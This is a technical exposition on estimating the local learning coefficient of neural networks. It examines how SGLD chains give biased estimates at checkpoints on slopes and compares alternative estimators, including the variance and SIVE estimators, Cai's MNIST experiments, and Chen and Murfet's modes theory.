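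The formula for the loss shows how a chain can leave one of these points without crossing a barrier. At the 5-gon, the sixth column is zero and the sixth bias is negative, so the network always outputs zero for that feature. The loss stays the same as long as the bias is negative. Once the bias becomes positive, the loss falls, reaching its minimum at a bias of 1/12, which gives the 5⁺-gon. A chain can therefore drift along the flat direction until the bias crosses zero, then move to lower loss. Smaller steps delay the crossing because the bias drifts more slowly.

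For their second set of estimates, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and ten chains of 10,000 steps at each of 18 critical points. They discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point, and averaged the rest. They sorted the points into groups of three with similar loss and chose a step size for each group by hand, so that most of its chains would be kept. The step sizes ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, with the smallest at the points with the highest loss.

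Theoretical values were available for three of the 18 points.

| Critical point | Loss | Theoretical LLC | Estimate | Standard deviation across retained chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.705 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.906 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.027 | 0.59 |

The estimates are too high by 10%, 17% and 6%. Each error is similar in size to the spread between chains, but the averages should be more precise than a single chain's estimate. If all ten chains passed, the standard errors would be about 0.27, 0.40 and 0.19, and the estimates would be 2.6 to 3.5 standard errors too high. Two of the estimates are also above 9, the highest LLC a minimum can have in a model with 18 weights. The estimate for the 5⁺-gon is also well above the one for the 6-gon, although the two have the same LLC. At these points, the method gives roughly the right LLC but can't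 reliably distinguish values that differ by about 1.

At the points with the highest loss, the longer chains did not make up for the smaller steps. They had 20 times as many steps as in the first experiment, but the step size was 2,000 times smaller. The noise could therefore spread a weight by only about 0.07 in a flat direction, compared with 0.7 before. These chains stayed near the critical point partly because they had little chance to leave. There is no theoretical value to compare with the estimates to check whether the chains explored enough.

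### What discarding chains does to the estimate

Discarding escaped chains makes sense if the checkpoint is a true minimum, because samples from another region are not relevant to its LLC. The 5% rule is also explicit, so other researchers can apply it in the same way, but how strict it is depends on the LLC.

Near a minimum with coefficient λ, the volume law implies that t times a sample's height above the minimum follows a gamma distribution with mean λ and variance λ. If the checkpoint is a small height Δ above the minimum, the expected estimate is λ − tΔ, and we can calculate how large tΔ must be for 5% of the samples to have a lower loss than the checkpoint.

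| λ | tΔ at which 5% of samples are below the checkpoint | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 8.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 84 | 16 |

With λ = 1, a typical chain fails the test when the error is only 5%, but with λ = 100 it can pass when the estimate is less than a fifth of the correct value. The rule is therefore a weak check on estimates for larger networks, whose LLCs are often in the hundreds.

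The test can also miss an escape. The 5⁺-gon's loss is only 0.0069 below the 5-gon's. With 5,000 examples and the standard temperature, t is about 587, so a chain that leaves the 5-gon and settles at the 5⁺-gon gives an estimate of about 8.5 − 4.1 = 4.4. Just under 4% of its samples would have a lower loss than the 5-gon, so it would usually pass the test. The published estimate for the 5-gon is above 7, which suggests that few of the retained chains spent long at the 5⁺-gon.

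Removing chains can also bias the average upwards. If the estimates from individual chains are normally distributed around a correct value of 1, with a standard deviation of 3, removing the negative ones raises the average to 2.8. The 5% rule is based on the samples rather than the sign of the estimate, but chains with many low-loss samples also tend to have low estimates, so the rule can raise the average too. This could have contributed to the high values for the three polygons. Measuring the effect would require the averages before and after filtering and the number of chains removed at each point.

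The rule does more harm on a slope, where the chains that fall below the starting loss are the evidence that the checkpoint is not a minimum. In the single-direction slope example, about 99.8% of the samples at equilibrium have a lower loss than the checkpoint, so every chain that reaches equilibrium would fail. Reporting that no chain passed would be informative, but lowering the step size until most chains pass would not, because a run that ends before the chain has moved far downhill can look healthy and give a positive estimate.

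Lau and colleagues also removed negative and diverging runs by hand from their ResNet18 study. They expected some of these failures because they had kept the sampler settings fixed across checkpoints. They report that the failures were rare enough that removing them did not change the LLC curves and only widened the error bars, because fewer repetitions remained.

This is a reasonable defence for diverging chains, which are numerical failures, but a weaker one for negative estimates, especially early in training. Each experiment had five random seeds, and the other seeds at the same stage of training are probably on a similar slope. If the five estimates at one checkpoint are −40, 10, 20, 30 and 60, their average is 16. Removing the negative one raises the average to 30, but the other four may also be too low for the same reason. It is better to keep the negative values on the plot, or at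 least to mark the checkpoints where they occurred.

### A direct test for a slope

The loss trace depends on the sampler settings, but the slope is a property of the checkpoint, and we can measure it without running a chain. Under a strong restoring term, the quadratic formula gives a negative estimate when

nβ‖∇L_n(w*)‖² > tr(H)/2.

The suggested test is to compute both sides and divide the left by the right. It is an inference from the quadratic calculation, not an established procedure, and Cai does not propose it. When the restoring term is strong, a ratio of 0.2 means the slope lowers the estimate by 20%, and a ratio above 1 means the estimate is negative.

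Whether a checkpoint passes or fails depends on the temperature. In the earlier example with 100 directions of curvature 1, one of which has a slope of 0.1, the two sides are 10 and 50 at t = 1,000, so the ratio is 0.2. The ratio is about 14 at t = 72,400 and 0.004 at t ≈ 22, the value that *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* used for its language models.

#### Measuring the two sides

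The squared length of a single minibatch gradient overestimates the left side on average, because noise in the gradient adds to its length. The expected squared length is ‖∇L_n‖² + tr(C)/m, where C is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients and m is the minibatch size. The second term comes from the noise and does not vanish at a minimum.

The error can be very large. For a model that reproduces the true distribution exactly, C is approximately equal to H at the minimum, so the shortcut would give a ratio of about 2t/m. With t = 72,400 and m = 500, the ratio is about 290, and an exact minimum would appear to fail the test by a wide margin.

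Two independent minibatches solve the problem. If their gradients are a and b, the expected value of the dot product a·b is exactly ‖∇L_n‖², because the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. A single product can be negative, and negative values must stay in the average, since removing them would bring back an upward bias. With K minibatches, we can average over all pairs by computing

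(‖sum of the gradients‖² − sum of their squared lengths) / (K(K − 1)).

This requires only two running totals. In the example with C = H, suppose the loss has 1,000 equally curved directions. The noise in one product would be about nine times the threshold, but averaging all the pairs from 130 minibatches would reduce it to a tenth of the threshold.

If the dataset is small enough, computing the full gradient is simpler. For a million examples and minibatches of 500, this takes 2,000 gradient computations, far fewer than the 50,000 in one of the longer chains.

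We can estimate the trace on the right side with random probes. We draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability and compute vᵀHv. The average over many draws approaches tr(H). Automatic differentiation can compute Hv without storing the Hessian, in about the time of a few gradient evaluations. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* estimated the trace for a small regression transformer from a batch of 1,024 samples, using the PyHessian library. It compared the trace with the LLC curve and did not use it to test for slopes.

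#### What the ratio can miss

When the restoring term is weak, the estimate can be poor even if the ratio is low. In the earlier example with one stiff direction and one nearly flat direction that has a slope, the two sides are 10 and 500 at t = 1,000, a ratio of 0.02, yet the equilibrium estimate at γ = 1 is about −495. The ratio doesn't reflect the problem in the flat direction because the stiff direction dominates the trace.

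The ratio can also be high when the estimate is nearly correct. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 and a slope of 1, and 99 others have a curvature of 0.01 and no slope. At t = 1,000, the ratio is about 2. But with γ = 0.01, the estimate is about 49.5, close to the correct value of 50, because the slope cancels the contribution of only one direction.

Unlike the LLC, the ratio also depends on the units of the weights. Measuring the flat direction of the two-direction example in units 100 times larger raises its curvature from 0.01 to 100 and its slope from 0.1 to 10. The ratio rises from 0.02 to about 180, although the loss is the same function as before. Rescaling adjacent layers of a ReLU network has a similar effect. Comparing ratios between checkpoints of the same training run is therefore safer than applying one cutoff to different networks.

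At a saddle, the gradient is zero, so the ratio is also zero as long as the trace is positive. Finding a saddle therefore requires the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which we can also estimate from products Hv. The two measurements are most useful together. At (0.2, 0.2) on Cai's toy loss u²v², the lowest eigenvalue is negative, as it would be at a saddle, but the ratio at t = 10,000 is 64, so the point is actually on a steep slope.

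Finally, the test describes the loss only near the checkpoint, and the sampler may not stay there. Ji and colleagues saw the sampler travel far from the checkpoint in Pythia-1B. For a model like that, a high ratio still shows that the checkpoint is on a slope, but a low ratio is little help in predicting where the sampler will go.

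## Replacing the reference loss or using the variance instead

In a bowl with a weak restoring term, the standard estimator is wrong on a slope only because it uses the checkpoint's loss as the reference loss. Subtracting the minimum loss instead would give the correct answer. Nobody knows the minimum loss near a checkpoint of a real network, but we can substitute another loss or use a formula that has no reference loss.

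### The lowest loss on the sampled path

One substitute for the reference loss is the lowest loss along the chain. The estimate then cannot be negative, because an average is never lower than the minimum of the same numbers. The substitute is accurate only if the chain reaches a loss close to the true minimum, which almost never happens in a space with many dimensions.

In a bowl with 1,000 weights and a weak restoring term, nβ times a sample's loss above the minimum averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. The lowest of 1,000 independent samples is at about 430 on this scale, so using it as the reference would give an estimate of about 70 instead of 500. With a million samples, the estimate would be about 100. It mostly reflects how much the loss fluctuates along the chain, and it grows with the length of the run.

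The same thing happened in Cai's MNIST networks. At epoch 100, the estimate was 373 with the checkpoint's loss as the reference and 91 with the lowest loss on the path. The estimates differ by 282 and t was 10,000, so the lowest loss on the path was about 0.028 above the checkpoint's loss of 0.016. The checkpoint's loss was therefore closer to the unknown minimum than any loss recorded on the path, which made the substitute a worse reference.

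Minibatch noise adds an error in the other direction. The lowest of many noisy losses tends to be one with strongly negative noise, so it can fall below the true minimum. Cai demonstrated this on the toy losses u² and u²v², using the average of 64 noisy evaluations at each step. After multiplication by t = 10,000, the noise in each average had a standard deviation of 2.5. Among 70,000 retained steps, the most negative error should be roughly four to five standard deviations, and Cai's approximate upper limit for the resulting inflation is 11.8. The measured estimates were 11.02 for u² and 10.98 for u²v², although the correct values at these settings are about 0.53 and 0.43. The two estimates are almost equal because both are nearly all noise. A longer chain would make the problem worse, because extreme errors are more likely over more steps.

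### The lowest loss at the end of training

Cai also tried a single reference for the whole training run, the lowest loss recorded by the chain that started from the final checkpoint. The resulting curve is therefore t times the average sampled loss, minus a constant. For the MNIST networks, it fell from 4,323 at epoch 1 to 503 at epoch 40 and 91 at epoch 100, as the average sampled loss fell from 0.477 to 0.095 and then 0.054.

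Such a curve mainly shows how much the loss will still fall by the end of training. If the minimum near an early checkpoint is 0.01 above the final reference, the difference adds 100 to the estimate at t = 10,000, whatever the shape of the loss around that minimum.

### Comparing two temperatures

Watanabe's paper on the WBIC also contains an estimator that does not need a reference loss. Near a minimum, the average sampled loss is approximately the minimum loss plus λ/t. If we sample at two inverse temperatures, t₁ and t₂, and subtract one average from the other, the unknown minimum loss cancels:

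λ̂ = (E₁[L_n] − E₂[L_n]) / (1/t₁ − 1/t₂).

A researcher who has already run the standard estimator at t and t/2 can apply the formula by doubling the estimate at t/2 and subtracting the estimate at t. In the earlier example of a single direction with curvature 1, slope 0.1 and γ = 1, the standard estimates are −2.0 at t = 500 and −4.5 at t = 1,000, so the formula gives 2(−2.0) − (−4.5) = 0.5, which is the LLC of the nearby minimum.

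The disadvantage is that the formula divides one small difference by another. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) measured the effect on a mixture of two Poisson distributions with λ = 0.75. When the two temperatures differed by a factor of 1.5, the estimates had a variance of 0.053 across simulated datasets. A factor of 5 reduced the variance to 0.0075. But with a factor of 1,000, the average estimate rose to 0.81, so the temperatures should not be too far apart.

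Takio and Suzuki propose a different reference, which they call the empirical loss. For each training example, they average the probability that the sampled models assign to it and take the negative logarithm, then average the results over the examples. This reference is computed from the whole collection of sampled models, not from any one setting of the weights. In the Poisson test, it gave estimates with an average of 0.758 and a variance of only 0.0043.

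All of their tests use small statistical models, and the method looks unsuitable for a checkpoint on a slope. Using the empirical loss requires samples at β = 1, which is much colder than β = 1/log n, so the samples would move further downhill. On a straight slope with gradient g, the estimate would be at least t(n − t)‖g‖²/γ. With a million examples, this lower bound is positive and about 13 times the size of the standard estimator's error.

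### From two temperatures to the variance

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, let the gap between the two temperatures shrink to zero, which turns the difference into a derivative. The derivation starts from the log normalizer,

A(t) = log ∫ exp(−tL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior or, in the local version, the Gaussian factor from the restoring term. Differentiating once gives A′(t) = −E[L_n], which is the average loss with a minus sign. Differentiating again gives A″(t) = E[L_n²] − E[L_n]², which is the variance of the loss over the sampled weights.

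Near a minimum with loss L_min and multiplicity 1, the volume law makes the integral approximately proportional to exp(−tL_min) · t^(−λ). Therefore:

- A(t) ≈ −tL_min − λ log t + a constant
- A′(t) ≈ −L_min − λ/t
- A″(t) ≈ λ/t²

The unknown minimum loss appears in the first derivative but not in the second. Multiplying the second derivative by t² gives the variance estimator:

λ̂_V = t² Var(L_n).

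Adding a constant c to the loss everywhere changes A(t) by −tc, which disappears when we differentiate twice. We can also see this directly, because the constant changes neither the density of the samples nor the spread of their losses.

In physics, the corresponding quantity is the heat capacity, the rate at which a system's energy rises with temperature. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) shows that its statistical counterpart is d/2 for a regular model with d parameters and the learning coefficient for a singular one. *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* (2023) tested the relationship on a neural network by training it and then adding noise at different temperatures. The standard deviation of the loss grew in proportion to the temperature, as expected if the heat capacity is constant. This proportionality failed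 when the noisy dynamics started right after initialization, so it may not hold at early checkpoints.

#### What Imai's theorem requires

Imai proved that the variance estimator is consistent: if β = c/log n for some constant c, it converges to λ as n grows. Its typical error shrinks only as 1/√(log n). The theorem has four conditions:

1. The weights lie in a closed and bounded set defined by analytic inequalities.
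2. The prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a positive differentiable one.
3. The log ratio of the true density to the model's density is an analytic function of the weights and has enough finite moments.
4. The "relatively finite variance" condition holds near the best weights.

Imai's proof differentiates Watanabe's large-n formula for the average loss. This step needs the derivative of the remainder to be small, and a bounded remainder does not guarantee this. The theorem also applies to the exact loss over the full dataset and a posterior over the whole set of weights. Cai adds that the result can be interpreted as a local coefficient only if the checkpoint is stationary and the samples stay concentrated around it as t grows.

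The estimator worked well in Imai's tests on small models. For a mixture of two normal distributions with λ = 0.75, the average estimate was 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000. Estimates from single datasets had a standard deviation of about 0.14. In reduced-rank regression, which fits a linear model of limited rank, the exact coefficients ranged from 5.5 to 17.5, and the average estimates over 100 simulated datasets were within 0.35 of them.

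#### Sensitivity to bad samples

A variance squares deviations, so a few outliers affect it more than they affect an average. Takio and Suzuki show this with a mixture of four normal distributions whose true coefficient is 1.25. In one run, the sampler produced some outliers, and the variance estimator returned 4.07 while their estimator returned 1.59. When they added artificial outliers and moved them gradually further away, the error grew quadratically for the variance estimator and linearly for theirs.

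For the same reason, a chain that has not finished descending can give a large positive value. If t is 10,000 and the loss falls steadily by a total of 0.01 over the retained steps, the drift alone adds about 833 to the variance estimate, but it puts t times the average loss only 50 above its final level. A longer burn-in therefore matters even more here than for the standard estimator.

### The slope remains

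A slope is not a constant, so it does not cancel. On a straight slope, the sampled weights form a Gaussian cloud with variance 1/γ in every direction. One side of the cloud is uphill from the other, which gives the loss a variance of ‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying by t² gives

λ̂_V = +t²‖g‖²/γ.

The standard estimator returns the same number with a minus sign. For a direction with slope g and curvature h, Cai's general formula gives a variance estimate of

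½ (th/(th + γ))² + t²g²γ²/(th + γ)³.

The table shows this for the earlier example with h = 1, g = 0.1 and t = 1,000. The LLC of the nearby minimum is 0.5.

| γ | Curvature term | Slope term | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.00001 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.413 | 0.075 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.056 | 1.481 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.751 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

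At γ = 1 the estimate looks right because the chain has moved to the minimum, 0.1 away from the checkpoint, and the estimate describes that point. A checkpoint with a slope of 0.5, much higher up the same parabola, would also give 0.50. A curve of such estimates would describe the minima that the sampler finds from each checkpoint. That could be interesting, but those minima may be far from the weights that training had reached.

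At γ = 100 the estimate still looks right, but only because the slope term offsets most of the drop in the curvature term. The slope term peaks at γ = 2th, where the estimate is about three times too high. When the restoring term is very strong, almost all of the estimate comes from the slope term.

A weak restoring term does not help if a sloped direction is nearly flat. In the earlier two-direction example, one direction has curvature 1,000 and no slope, and the other has curvature 0.01 and a slope of 0.1. At t = 1,000 and γ = 1, the variance estimate is 8.4, while the LLC of the minimum is 1. The variance estimate is much closer than the standard estimate of about −495, but also easier to mistake for a valid result.

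At a saddle, the variance estimate completely hides the problem, because its curvature term is a square and so a direction that curves downwards contributes positively. With h = −1, t = 1,000 and γ = 2,000, such a direction contributes −0.5 to the standard estimate but +0.5 to the variance estimate, as a strongly curved upward direction would at weak γ.

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* mentions Imai's variance estimator as an alternative but keeps the checkpoint's loss as the reference, and interprets a negative estimate as a sign that the checkpoint is not a minimum. The variance estimator is never negative, so switching to it removes this useful warning. It is better to compute both statistics from the same chain.

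In the quadratic model, each direction at a minimum contributes c/2 to the standard estimate and c²/2 to the variance estimate, where c = th/(th + γ) lies between 0 and 1. The variance estimate should therefore be smaller than the standard one, or about equal to it if the restoring term is weak. If it is clearly larger, the checkpoint may be on a slope or at a saddle, or the sampling may have gone wrong. This comparison is an inference from the formulas, and passing it does not prove that the checkpoint is a minimum.

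### Cai's correction for minibatch noise

Imai's formula uses the loss over the full dataset, but a neural-network sampler usually records minibatch losses. Minibatch noise adds to the variance, which the formula multiplies by t². If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 0.09 to the estimate at t = 30, but about 524,000 at t = 72,400.

Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) measures this noise and subtracts it:

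1. At each retained step, draw N fresh minibatches and compute the loss on each of them without moving the weights.
2. Average the N losses, and compute their sample variance, s².
3. Compute the variance of these averages across the retained steps.
4. Subtract the average value of s²/N, which estimates the noise left in the averages, and multiply the result by t².

With N = 2, this is nearly the covariance between the first and second evaluations along the chain. Both evaluations share the real changes in loss, but their noise is independent, so it adds nothing to the covariance on average.

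#### What the theorem covers

Cai proved that SIVE is unbiased given the retained weights, meaning that the expected value of the corrected estimate is exactly t² times the sample variance of the noiseless losses at those weights. The proof assumes that the evaluation errors are independent with mean zero and that the evaluation minibatches do not affect how the chain moves. The amount of noise may differ from step to step, and the chain need not have reached equilibrium.

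The guarantee covers only the noise in the recorded losses, not errors from large steps, noisy gradients or short chains. It also does not imply that the result equals an LLC, because the theorem holds for a chain sliding down a slope as well as for one exploring a minimum.

The conditions also rule out some common shortcuts. The standard procedure records the loss on the same minibatch that determines the next step, so SIVE needs separate loss evaluations. Researchers must also decide which steps to keep before looking at the losses, so they can't discard chains because their losses fell too low. The guarantee also applies only if negative estimates are kept. Replacing them with zero raises the average, especially when N is small. On u²v², Cai's estimates with this replacement averaged 1.83 for N = 2 and 0.43 for N = 64.

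#### The toy test

Cai tested the correction on both toy losses with t = 10,000 and N = 64, adding a hidden constant to the loss. The chains used exact gradients, so only the recorded losses had minibatch-like noise. Each value below is an average over five trials.

| Statistic | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, true minimum as reference | 0.528 | 0.398 |
| Average loss, lowest recorded loss as reference | 11.02 | 10.98 |
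| Variance, uncorrected | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| Variance, corrected (SIVE) | 0.576 | 0.431 |

The noise should add 6.25 to the uncorrected variance, which explains nearly all of the difference between the last two rows. The LLC is 1/2 for both losses, but the correct values for this test differ slightly from 1/2. For u², the finite step size raises the expected variance estimate to 0.554. For u²v², exact sampling would give 0.425. The SIVE estimates are close to both values.

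The chains for u²v² started on the slope at (0.2, 0.2), where the standard estimator would be strongly negative. SIVE gave a sensible value because the weak restoring term let the chains move down into the valley, as in the first row of the slope table.

#### Cost and software

The extra evaluations can take a lot of compute. For the MNIST networks, Cai used 512 minibatches of 64 examples at every step, or 32,768 examples, although the correction needs them only at retained steps. The whole training set has 60,000 examples, so evaluating all of it at every second step would have taken slightly less compute and left no noise to correct. SIVE is more useful for datasets that are too large for repeated full evaluations.

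DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, the page for an open-source package that estimates LLCs, lists no variance estimator among its features. The package's main LLC function returns the standard estimate and the loss at every step. The variance of those losses would give an uncorrected estimate. The package can also evaluate several batches at each draw and store the individual losses, so a researcher could add the correction if the batches meet the theorem's conditions.

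### Five MNIST networks, five statistics

Cai computed all five statistics for the MNIST networks, running five chains from each checkpoint with t = 10,000. The radius of the restoring term, 1/√γ, equaled the root-mean-square size of the checkpoint's weights. The table gives the averages over the five networks.

| Statistic | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, checkpoint as reference | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
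| Average loss, lowest on the path as reference | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss, lowest at the end of training as reference | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected (SIVE) | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the checkpoint-referenced estimate and the corrected variance rise, while the other three statistics fall. Someone who read a row as a measure of complexity could conclude that the networks became simpler or more complex late in training, depending on the row.

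Cai's main result, shown in the two variance rows, is that the corrected variance rose late in training while the uncorrected variance fell. In every network, the corrected variance fell by 86% to 88% from epoch 1, reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28% to 39%. The uncorrected variance, which is the sum of the corrected variance and the noise, fell in every network from epoch 40 to epoch 100. It fell by 242 on average, because the noise fell by 290 while the corrected variance rose by 48. Noise made up 55% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100.

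The late rise does not depend on choosing epoch 40 as the starting point. Averaged over networks, the corrected variance is higher at epoch 100 than at any epoch between 30 and 60, and the uncorrected variance is lower. This is good evidence that the correction reveals a change in the sampled losses that the uncorrected variance does not show, at least for this kind of network and at this radius. We cannot tell from this whether the change comes from degeneracy, the slope or the sampler.

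The early values are clearly not LLCs. At random initialization, where the checkpoint-referenced estimate was most negative, the corrected variance was 4,650, its highest value in the run. The corrected variance was above the checkpoint-referenced estimate through epoch 26 and below it afterwards. By the comparison suggested earlier, the problem affects at least the first quarter of training.

The samples were also far from the checkpoints. At the epochs where Cai checked the distance, the root-mean-square displacement of the weights matched the restoring radius to within about 1%. A typical sample was therefore about as far from the checkpoint as the checkpoint was from all-zero weights. This match also means that in most directions the restoring term, more than the loss, determined how far the samples spread.

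### Changing the restoring radius

Cai repeated the measurement with half, twice and four times the usual radius. Each doubling of the radius divides γ by four. The table gives the corrected variance.

| Radius | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 | Average change, epoch 40 to 100 | Networks with a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,170 | 65 | 70 | +5.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Usual | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | +48 | 5 of 5 |
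| Twice | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | +101 | 5 of 5 |
| Four times | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | +53 | 4 of 5 |

The early fall occurred in all 20 combinations of network and radius, and the late rise in 19, so the pattern is more robust than the values. At epoch 40, the corrected variance is 13 times as large at the widest radius as at the narrowest, with no sign of a plateau that could suggest a single underlying coefficient.

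The contrast with the uncorrected variance is less robust. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected variance fell by 346 at half the usual radius and by 8 at twice the usual radius, but rose by 76 at four times the usual radius. At that largest radius, the corrected and uncorrected variances both rose on average, so the correction did not reverse the trend. As with the standard estimate, the fixed step size may account for some of these differences.

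### Trying to remove the linear part

Cai also tried to remove the slope directly by computing the gradient g over the full training set at each checkpoint and subtracting g·(w − w*) from every recorded loss. Cai then applied the noise correction to the variance of what remained. If the late rise came only from curvature, it should have survived this subtraction.

The result did not hold. The average change between epochs 40 and 100 became −45, −65, −818 and −8,999, from the narrowest radius to the widest. The remaining variance rose in only 3 of the 20 combinations. The results also varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 119 at the usual radius and about 8,400 at the widest.

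This does not prove that the slope caused the late rise. At the usual radius, the rise of 48 is the sum of changes of −65 in the variance of the remainder, −167 in the variance of the linear part, and +280 in a term from their covariance. With such a large covariance, it makes little sense to divide the rise between slope and curvature.

The one-direction example shows how the subtraction can go wrong. At γ = 1, the samples lie around the minimum, where the total loss is level because the slope at the checkpoint and the curvature cancel. Subtracting the linear part removes the slope but keeps the curvature, which leaves a parabola centred on the checkpoint. The samples lie partway up the side of this parabola, so the variance estimate rises from the correct 0.50 to 10.5.

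The subtraction works when the restoring term keeps the samples so close to the checkpoint that the gradient hardly changes. At γ = 1,000,000, the subtraction leaves almost exactly the curvature term, but that term is only 0.0000005, far too small to measure in a noisy chain. In Cai's MNIST experiments, the samples were much farther from the checkpoints. Cai therefore presents the corrected variance as a diagnostic specific to a stated restoring radius, not as an LLC or a measure of curvature alone.

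## Treating the checkpoint as a minimum of a different loss

Unlike the earlier remedies, this proposal keeps the standard estimator and reinterprets its result. A checkpoint that is not a minimum of the training loss may still be a minimum of a similar loss, and the estimate may be the LLC of that loss.

### The conjecture

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had expected chains that start far from any minimum to follow the loss downhill, which would spoil the estimates. But with a strong enough restoring term, the estimates were stable throughout training. In an appendix to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a version of the transformer study cited earlier, they speculate that the estimator may be returning "the LLC of a different potential", meaning a different loss function that has a critical point at the checkpoint, and they leave the question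 to future work.

Nobody can test the conjecture in this form, because such a function always exists. Take the loss w₁ + w₂² + w₃² at the origin. Removing the linear term leaves w₂² + w₃², which has a minimum there with an LLC of 1. Squaring the whole loss also gives a function with a minimum at the origin, but with an LLC of 1/2. A test would need a rule for choosing the other loss before anyone runs the estimator, a check that the checkpoint is a local minimum of that loss (a saddle is also a critical point), and an independent value for its LLC.

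*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives an example of a well-specified change of loss. It estimates LLCs under a loss whose settings differ from those used in training, and justifies this by showing that the relevant sets of minima are the same for all settings. However, its sampler runs on the new loss, while the sampler in the conjecture runs on the old one.

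Negative estimates limit the conjecture's scope. The estimate cannot be negative under a loss that is lowest at the checkpoint, so Cai's estimate of −3,161 after one epoch differs by at least 3,161 from the estimate under any such loss.

The stability also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require a second loss. For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues used a high temperature (t = nβ ≈ 22) and a strong restoring term (γ = 100). At equilibrium on a straight slope with a gradient of length 1, these settings lower the estimate by t²/γ, or about 4.7, while t = 72,400 and γ = 1 would lower it by about 5 billion. Hoogland and colleagues' settings therefore make moderate slopes nearly harmless. They also weaken the signal, since a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.09 instead of 0.5.

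### Modes of the data

Chen and Murfet (2025) propose a candidate for the other loss in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. Their theory covers sequence models, such as language models, which predict a continuation y from a context x, where both are strings of tokens (words or pieces of words). The probabilities of all strings of a given length form a tensor, an array with one index per position. Grouping the positions into context and continuation turns the tensor into a matrix of conditional probabilities q(y|x), with one column per context and one row per continuation.

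A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into a sum of simple components, which Chen and Murfet call modes. Each mode consists of a pattern over contexts, a pattern over continuations and a singular value s that gives its strength. Common contexts get more weight because the calculation is equivalent to multiplying each column by √q(x) and then applying the ordinary decomposition.

The simplest mode is an "absolute bigram", a context x that always has the same continuation, which never follows any other context. Its singular value s is √q(x), so a context with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has s = 0.01. Chen and Murfet also ran a similar decomposition on the Pile, a large text collection. The strongest patterns included a comma after words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly", and "to" after "in response" and "in order".

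To simplify the data, they rank the modes by strength and drop those below a cutoff. They then choose the probability distribution that the remaining modes can form that is closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call this the effective true distribution, and it defines an effective loss. They argue that if the remaining modes are the ones the network has learned, the checkpoint is more likely to be a local minimum of the effective loss than of the true one.

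This definition does not always give a distribution. The probabilities after each context must add up to 1, which is possible only if the continuation pattern of every dropped mode adds up to zero. The pattern of an absolute bigram adds up to 1, so dropping the bigram leaves its context with no prediction, and no effective distribution exists. This does not affect Chen and Murfet's main theorem, because its proof works for any second distribution.

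### One large mode and one small one

Suppose two contexts are equally common and have the same two possible continuations. The first continuation has a probability of 51% after the first context and 49% after the second. The matrix's large mode (s = 0.707) represents each continuation occurring half the time, and its small mode (s = 0.014) represents the difference between the contexts. Dropping the small mode makes every probability 50%.

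Now take a model with two weights. Raising u increases the log odds of the first continuation after both contexts, while raising v increases them after the first context and decreases them after the second. At u = v = 0 the model predicts 50% everywhere, so it has learned the large mode but not the small one. This point is an exact minimum of the effective loss, with an LLC of 1. The true loss equals the effective loss minus 0.01v, so the same point has a slope of 0.01 under the true loss. The curvature is 0.25 in both directions. With γ = 1, the quadratic formula gives these estimates:

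| t | Effective loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 72,400 | 1.00 | −13.5 |

At t = 100, the estimate under the true loss is close to the LLC of the effective loss even though the checkpoint is on a slope, so the conjecture is right in this case. The checkpoint's loss is 0.0002 above the true minimum, and in this example that gap equals s². The unlearned mode therefore cancels the whole estimate when t reaches about 1/s², or 5,000.

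### The insensitivity theorem

Chen and Murfet's theorem limits how much the two estimates can differ. It uses four constants, each of which must hold throughout a region that contains every chain:

- A is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the gradients of the true and effective losses.
- B is an upper limit on the difference between the two losses themselves.
- M limits how fast the gradient of the true loss changes as the weights move, so it is at least as large as the curvature in any direction.
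- Q limits how steep the true loss is.

Two chains start at the checkpoint and receive the same random noise, but one follows the true loss and the other the effective loss. For a fixed step size, and leaving out small error terms that can be made negligible with enough data, the two estimates differ with high probability by less than

t²QA/(γ − tM) + 2tB.

The first term accounts for how far apart the chains can move. The second accounts for the direct effect of the difference between the losses, which enters twice, in the sampled average and in the reference loss.

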